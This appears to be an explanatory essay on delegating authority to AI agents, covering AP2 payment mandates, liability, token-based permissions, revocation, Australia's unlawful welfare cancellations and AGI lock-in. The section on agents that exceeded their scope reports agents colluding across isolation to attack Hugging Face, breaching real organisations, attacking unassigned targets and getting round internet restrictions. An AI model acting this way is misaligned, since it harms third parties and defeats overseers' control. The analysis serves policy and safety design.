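The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, turns some of a shopper's instructions into enforced limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a person who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100 but won't be there to approve the purchase. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

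1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the shopper wants and drafts the limits. They appear on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model.
2. The shopper confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the shoes and the permitted shops. The payment mandate gives the card and the price limit. Both contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
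3. The price falls to $94. The shop sends the agent a signed statement of the order. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, which are tied to this order by its hash, and sends them with the open ones.
4. The shop checks the signatures, recalculates the hash and compares the order with every limit in the checkout mandate. The company that holds the card details checks the payment mandate before it releases a means of payment.
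5. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts, which state the error if a check failed.

The shop and the card company don't have to trust the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. They must run their checks in ordinary code even if they use AI for everything else. If the agent tried to buy shoes for $140, the payment would fail no matter what reasons it gave.

At least one rule still depends on the agent's compliance. The agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, because otherwise it could buy the shoes twice. A shop can't see what the agent has shown to other shops. The card company is better placed to notice a duplicate purchase, since both payments would pass through it.

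A mandate also enforces only the wishes that someone has turned into a check. Another example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to enforce, but "close to the main stage" is hard to enforce unless the agent translates it into a list of seating blocks, which the shopper then has to check for mistakes. A shop that isn't sure it can meet a vague request can require the shopper to come back and confirm.

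### Who bears the loss

Suppose the shoes arrive and the shopper hates them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an early question in such a dispute is whether the agent acted within the authority the shopper gave it. The signed mandates are good evidence on that point, but AP2 leaves it to the card networks to determine who pays.

Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) sets out how the networks' current rules would probably apply.

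| What happened | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The shopper denies authorising the purchase, and the agent used a card network's own agent programme | The bank that issued the card |
| The shopper denies authorising it, and the agent typed card details into an ordinary checkout | The shop, unless the bank authenticated the payment |
| The shopper accepts that the agent bought the shoes but says they are the wrong ones | The shop, unless it can show that the order matched the mandate and the listing |

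Chargeflow sells dispute services to merchants, so it has a reason to stress how exposed they are, but the law firm Goodwin reaches a similar conclusion in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). US credit rules let people dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that a seller didn't deliver as agreed. Someone who merely dislikes the agent's choice therefore has an incentive to call it a delivery problem, and in practice the merchant bears the loss.

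Visa's rules of October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. But they set no special procedure for disputes, so it isn't clear how much weight a bank will give that rule when a customer complains. American Express has promised to protect eligible cardholders from a registered agent's mistakes, but hasn't published how it will treat the shops.

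No network rule makes developers liable for their agents' mistakes, although the developer may be the only party that could have prevented them. This is a weakness because the loss falls on shops, which can check an order against a mandate but can't improve the agent. Shops could correct this through their contracts with developers, but large retailers are much more likely to win such terms than small ones.

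### The protocol's present state and its rivals

In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). The FIDO Alliance says people from Mastercard and Visa chair the group now developing the payment standards. In July, Lumar (2026), which tracks how websites adopt such standards, classed AP2 as in early pilots and found no verified production use by outside companies. The published specification was still at version 0.2 in August.

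AP2 has several rivals, though some do different jobs. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol passes orders and payment details to shops. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops tell approved agents from malicious bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues card credentials tied to one registered agent. A Visa pilot supports more than one of these protocols, so shops may not have to choose just one.

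The newest competitor, ChatGPT Wallet, relies on approval instead of open mandates. OpenAI launched it on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, for a limited group of US subscribers. Chargeflow reports that users approve each purchase with a biometric check, and must approve it again if a key detail of the order changes. Visa also expected people to approve most agent purchases at first, according to Fortune (2026). This is a sensible way to start, but the person waiting for the shoes to drop below $100 would have to be available to approve the purchase when they did.

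### Passing authority down a chain

AP2's current specification doesn't cover one agent handing a mandate to another. The DeepMind framework mainly addresses that problem and sets five requirements. Whoever delegates a task should keep reassessing whether the delegate can do it, be able to replace the delegate partway through, and keep records that show who did what. Agents should find work through markets, where they bid for tasks and build reputations. One agent's failure or misuse should not bring down the whole network. The paper proposes this design but doesn't test it.

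One of its rules is to delegate a task only if someone can check the result, and otherwise to split the task until someone can check each part. The benefit office's agent could split "find out whether this person was overpaid" into fetching six payslips and doing a calculation, each of which is easy to check. Splitting works less well for "decide whether repayment would cause hardship", because the difficult part is weighing the pieces together. Splitting can also hide harm, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, because someone could divide an illicit project into parts that each look innocent.

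Their rule for permissions is that authority may only shrink as agents pass it on. If the office delegates to agent A, A to B and B to C, then

permissions of C ⊆ permissions of B ⊆ permissions of A

where ⊆ means "is contained in". A might have access to 400 claim files for a month. It could let B read one of those files for a day, and B could let C read only the earnings page for an hour. If an attacker takes over C, the attacker gets one page.

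Software can enforce this with tokens, digital passes that a file server checks before opening anything. Anyone holding a token can add restrictions to it, but later holders can't remove them, because each restriction becomes part of the token's signature through a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse. The paper suggests adding such tokens to existing protocols because the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools and data, has no native way to pass on only part of a permission.

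The rule limits each delegate but not necessarily their total. Suppose A has a budget of 100 and lets ten other agents spend up to 100 each. None of them has more authority than A, yet together they could spend 1,000. The office also needs a shared count of spending, or a rule that A must divide its budget instead of copying it.

In the DeepMind framework, responsibility passes up the chain. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C makes a mistake, A holds B liable and B then claims against C. The user can't be expected to inspect every agent in a long chain, so the framework includes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent can't pay damages, so in practice a company has to accept the liability on its behalf. The framework also has agents put up money in advance,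 but this would work only for losses smaller than the deposit.

### Taking authority back

A principal who loses confidence in an agent has to revoke both the agent's authority and any authority it has passed on. Tomašev and colleagues want an automatic trigger that cancels tokens throughout the chain if an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious.

How well revocation works depends on how quickly everyone learns about it. If a server checks the list of cancelled tokens every ten minutes and an agent takes one action a second, the agent can take up to 600 actions after the office has withdrawn the agent's authority. Checking the list before every action would prevent this, but it would slow each action and stop all work whenever the list is unavailable. Tokens that expire quickly are a useful second defence because they stop working even if no cancellation message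 arrives.

Revoking a mandate doesn't undo what the agent has already done. AP2 has no way to reverse a payment, so if the shopper revokes the mandate after the agent has bought the shoes, they have to return them or open a dispute.

An agent can keep running after its mandate is revoked. Ferreira (2026) points out in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that a customer may have the power to revoke the mandate while the vendor has the power to shut the agent down. If the benefit office revokes the mandate of a vendor's agent, the agent can no longer act for the office, but it may still be running with copies of claimants' files. The office's contract should therefore require the vendor to stop the agent and delete the files on request.

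### The Autonomy Under Law proposal

Tokens show what an agent can technically do, but not whether the person who issued them had the legal right to do so or who must pay for any damage. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) calls this the "legal attribution gap" and proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture to close it.

Under the proposal, an independent registry would list every agent and tie it to at least one identified person or company. Each agent would carry a machine-readable legal document stating the terms of its authority. Software would check each act against those terms and the legislation and court decisions then in force. Revoking an agent's registration would end its authority, and organisations would deal only with registered agents.

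Blycha and colleagues also argue that under existing law, a company can't escape liability by saying its agent was unpredictable. In negligence law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be. Published incidents have shown agents exceeding their instructions, so a company should expect that kind of harm. On this view, a responsible director couldn't approve an agent unless its authority were limited and could be revoked.

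The argument is persuasive for damage to people or property. Courts in many common-law countries are more reluctant to award negligence damages to people who have lost only money, as most people would through a bad purchase. Contract and consumer law would often matter more in those cases.

The gap may also be smaller than the paper suggests when only one company is involved. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case the paper cites, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal could tell whose chatbot it was without a registry. A registry would be more useful when agents from five companies cause a loss together and each company's records show only part of what happened.

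The legal check on each act would be the hardest part to build. A program can easily enforce a spending limit, but the check would also have to interpret vague legal terms such as "reasonable" within a fraction of a second. A second language model could do that, but it might make the same mistakes as the agent. Blycha and colleagues list empirical testing as an open question and unregistered agents as a limit of the design. Someone using an agent for fraud is unlikely to register it.

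A court may soon consider some of these questions. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. The allegations cover several cyberattacks, including one on the AI company Hugging Face in July.

### Agents that exceeded their scope

The Hugging Face attack began in an OpenAI test of hacking skills. After an independent investigation, METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. In pursuing their assigned goal, they attacked a target nobody had authorised.

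Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The company said the tests were misconfigured. By that account, the breaches were partly a failure of enforced limits, which is a reason not to rely on a single limit.

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured in simulation how often AI agents attack targets outside their assignment. It tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model carried out an unrequested attack on such targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, but the result doesn't support the hope that more capable agents will automatically respect their limits better.

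OpenAI later shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. By then, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, according to the Associated Press.

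These decisions are evidence that developers find such problems before release and sometimes act on them at considerable cost. The tests also involved hacking tasks and, in the institute's case, deliberately weakened safeguards, so the 29% rate can't be assumed to hold for a shopping agent's purchases. But they do show that telling an agent to stay in scope isn't a reliable limit by itself, even for companies that know their own models well.

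### How much to delegate

A principal can estimate the risk of delegating to an AI agent by multiplying the chance that the agent exceeds its instructions by the most harm it could then do. Better instructions and training reduce that chance, and enforced limits reduce the possible harm.

Suppose an agent saves the benefit office 10 in staff time on each claim, but on one claim in 1,000 it leaks every file it can open, at a cost of 50 per file.

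| Files the agent can open | Worst loss | Expected loss per claim |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Only the current claim | 50 | 0.05 |

With access to all the files, the agent costs far more than it saves. A new model that halved the leaks would still leave an expected loss of 2,500 per claim. Restricting the agent to one file makes it clearly worthwhile without improving the model. The leak rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and a real office would rarely know its own rate. This is another reason to prefer limits that work whatever the rate is.

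Tight limits can also keep an agent from finding problems, since an agent that can open only one file won't notice that the same employer has misreported wages for 40 people. Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent earn wider permissions through a good record, though they note that an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. The office could reduce that problem by counting only results that someone has checked, and only from claims as difficult as those the agent would handle next.

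For now, the office could let an agent read one claim at a time, request missing payslips with a fixed letter and draft an explanation for an official. Ordinary code would calculate the debt and block any demand for payment that wasn't backed by full payroll records. The agent could still word its draft badly or ask for the wrong month's payslip, but it could not take money from anyone.

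## Revising and ending the delegation

The benefit office's rules may suit the year they were written but become wrong later, even if nobody edits the program. Four kinds of change can cause this.

| What changes | Example in the benefit office | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The law | Parliament lets officials waive small debts, but the program still demands them | Parliament amended the provision after a lawyer last compared it with the program |
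| The population | Overpayments fall from 2% of claims to 1% | Payslips confirm a smaller share of the demands |
| The value of money | The hardship line stays at 800 a month while prices rise | Fewer households qualify, but evictions don't fall |
| People's behaviour | Claimants learn that the office ignores gaps of less than 50 | Unusually many claims have gaps just below 50 |

A change in the population can be mistaken for an improvement in the program. Suppose overpayments fall from 2,000 a year to 1,000 because employers report wages faster. At the high threshold, the program would send 600 right demands and 495 wrong ones, so the share of right demands would drop from 71% to 55%. A manager who watched only the total number of demands would see it fall from 1,690 to 1,095 and might think the program had improved.

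Inflation is easier to anticipate. If prices rise 3% a year, 800 will buy after ten years what 595 buys now, so a household will have to be much poorer to count as in hardship. Linking the sum to a price index mostly solves this, though a general index can lag behind the cost of food and heating.

A change in the law is the hardest to detect from results, because the program keeps producing the same figures. The office can instead record which provision each rule carries out, and have a lawyer check the rule whenever Parliament amends that provision.

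### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

In Australia, nobody made that check when Parliament changed the rules for stopping jobseekers' payments. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, people who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks collect demerits. Those with five demerits enter a "penalty zone" if officials judge them capable of meeting the requirements. The first failure in that zone costs them one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks'. A third cancels the payment, and they have to reapply and go without money for four weeks.

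The law originally required the government to impose these penalties on anyone in the zone who had no reasonable excuse. In April 2022 Parliament changed the wording from "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment but turned up the same afternoon.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the cancellations continued as before. Officials decided only whether the person had an excuse. If they recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment.

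The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had drafted the amendment believing it only brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia, which runs the payments, asked what removing the word "must" would mean and said a meeting about it was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR repeated that it didn't intend to change any processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Later quality checks missed the problem because both agencies assumed the automation was lawful.

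The result was 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but, on average, 16% of people using the employment service.

### The pause and the restart

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July without announcing it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but thought the March draft was enough to act on.

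If the cancellations were spread evenly over time, about a third came after the lawyers' warning. Continuing them saved the government little. Repayments have averaged about A$1,450 per person, so pausing cancellations would have cost roughly A$50,000 a month even if every one had been justified.

By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,964. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this process unfair because people seeking compensation for further losses had to find old records, even though the agencies had caused the error. DEWR began a new round in October 2026, using its own data to invite people likely to be eligible.

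DEWR had meanwhile paused several other penalties. On 26 October 2026, cancellations restarted for people who don't reconnect with their employment service within four weeks, as did suspensions for refusing work. The cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful remain paused until officials can properly consider each person's circumstances. Duggan (2026), in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, expected that to take until the first quarter of 2027, nearly five years after Parliament changed the law.

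Duggan, who heads DEWR, argues that the department has a responsibility to operate the system Parliament enacted. This is fair, because an agency that pauses a law indefinitely comes close to repealing it. But in 2022 Parliament also required DEWR to adopt a Digital Protections Framework for jobseekers, which was still a draft in late October 2026.

In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), five organisations object that more than 80,000 payments a year were cancelled under the resumed rules before the pause, and that callers to DEWR's helpline routinely wait over three hours. They also point out that payment suspensions continued throughout the pause. Suspensions affected nearly 240,000 people every three months, according to ACOSS (2025), one of the five.

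Another of the organisations, the advocacy group Economic Justice Australia, estimates from its own analysis that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. The figure of 964 covers only one section of the Act, so the full number could be much higher.

### Deciding in advance how to change the mandate

When a scheme has an end date, somebody must decide whether to continue it, but they can renew it without examining it. In Britain, *Secretary of State Determination under Regulation 5* (2026) extended a "temporary" period in the Universal Credit rules to March 2027, under regulations dating from 2015. Ontario ran five payment programmes for families between 2020 and 2023, and officials could have fixed each programme's faults in the next. They instead repeated faults such as paying whichever parent applied first without checking who had custody, according to Ombudsman Ontario's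 *Ombudsman investigation finds Ministry of Education direct payment programs unfairly denied payments* (2026).

The benefit office could have continuing authority to use its program, while the program's thresholds expire each year unless the minister renews them after publishing the latest error rates. The Treasury's yearly restatement of the Bank of England's target works similarly. If the minister misses the deadline, the demands should stop, but a program that pays benefits should continue with the old thresholds.

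The mandate should also specify who can change what. The legislature might set the hardship line and a permitted range for the demand threshold, and let the head of the office choose a value within that range. Harsher rules need notice. Duggan announced the October restart almost 12 weeks ahead, which gave people time to learn the rules. A change that means fewer people receive demands can take effect at once, but a minister might use such a change to please voters before an election. The office should therefore publish it the same day and let it lapse after three months unless the legislature confirms it.

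To judge whether a software update amounts to a new rule, the office can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past claims. Suppose 40 results differ. If the old result was unlawful in all 40, the update is a repair. If the old result was lawful in any of them, the office has changed its policy and should follow the procedure for a new rule.

Software repairs need the same test. DEWR fixed two faults that had kept people in the penalty zone too long, and the fixes caused a third, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. The third fault affected people who should have left the zone after DEWR removed a demerit, so a test would have caught it only if the past cases included people in that situation. An amendment to the law should also trigger a test, even if the program hasn't changed.

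The mandate also needs a trigger for suspension. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework decisions and information for participants* states that the Secretary will stop decisions immediately if he has "reasonable concerns" about their lawfulness. This is an improvement, but officials can take a long time to decide that a concern is reasonable. The benefit office could set a deadline, so that the program stops 14 days after a lawyer warns in writing that a rule may be unlawful, unless an independent lawyer has confirmed that the rule is lawful. The program could also stop if fewer than 80% of demands in a random sample are right, the minimum implied by its costs.

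The office should test whether it can stop the automated system. In Australia, an automated system cancelled 45 more people's payments after the Secretary had decided to pause cancellations.

### Keeping withdrawal possible

A principal may be legally free to withdraw a program but unable to manage without it. The staff who used to do the work may have left, the supplier may control the data, and the office may have no working manual process.

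Duggan told a Senate committee that the remaining penalties needed "more substantive changes to IT systems, procedures and training for human decision makers", according to AAP's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*. Officials had been involved in the cancellations all along, but they had not considered whether a penalty was appropriate either, so switching off the automatic step would not have made their decisions lawful. A manual process must also comply with current law.

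The benefit office can pause its demands for a while, but it has to keep deciding who should receive a benefit. If each claim takes ten minutes, deciding 100,000 claims a year by hand would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time jobs. An office that has relied on software for years may have nobody trained to do the work.

Officials could keep in practice by deciding a random 2% of claims before seeing the program's result. This would take about 330 hours a year, a fifth of one full-time job. These decisions would also provide an independent sample for detecting the changes in the table above. Once a year, the office could switch the program off for a day and have staff handle that day's 400 claims, which would take about 67 hours of work. If they managed only 100, the office would know that it had to hire people or decide which claims to handle first.

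The contract with the supplier should let the office withdraw if the law changes, and require the supplier to hand over the rules, logs and data in a form another system can read. It should also require the supplier to keep the program running during the handover at a price agreed in advance. The office should negotiate these terms before it signs, since it will have little bargaining power once it depends on the program.

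### Mandates that could last indefinitely

Institutions also change because the people who run them retire, die or change their minds. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do, could remove this source of change. An institution run by AGI could then follow the same mandate for millions of years or longer.

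Computers can copy a mandate exactly and repair damaged copies from intact ones. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies in different places and replaces any lost copies annually. If each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in a year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰.

The meaning of a text can shift even if its wording stays the same, as has happened with many constitutions. The institution could guard against this by preserving an AI system that understood the founders' aims and consulting an unchanged copy whenever a new question arose. AI could also do the institution's work and defend it, so officials and soldiers could no longer force a change by refusing to cooperate. If most of the world's economic and military powers supported the institution at the start, outsiders might be too weak to overthrow it. The paper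 claims that this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

Some people would want a delegation that is hard to revise or end because it would make promises much more credible than an independent central bank can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that "treaty bots" could verifiably enforce agreements between states, which is difficult now. Two rivals might then agree to limit their weapons because neither could cheat.

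The same paper warns that such technologies could help regimes entrench themselves. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) raises the related concern that systems could lock in today's values while people's moral views continue to develop. Many governments would still permit slavery if they had frozen their laws in 1800. Even a mandate that everyone supports at first may contain a mistake nobody has noticed.

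The lock-in argument assumes that developers can make AGI reliably pursue a chosen goal, which they can't yet do even with current agents. It also assumes that the copies don't share a fault, such as an error in the original. The institution also has to remain stronger than its rivals, and its founders have to want a mandate that later generations can't amend.

Holden Karnofsky used the idea of lock-in to argue that this century could be the most important in history. He relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, and he admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". The later paper supplies much of the missing detail, but nobody can test a prediction about millions of years.

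A temporary commitment can be useful. Two states could have a treaty bot enforce their weapons limits for 20 years and then decide whether to renew them, though each would have a reason to prepare to rearm as the expiry date approached.
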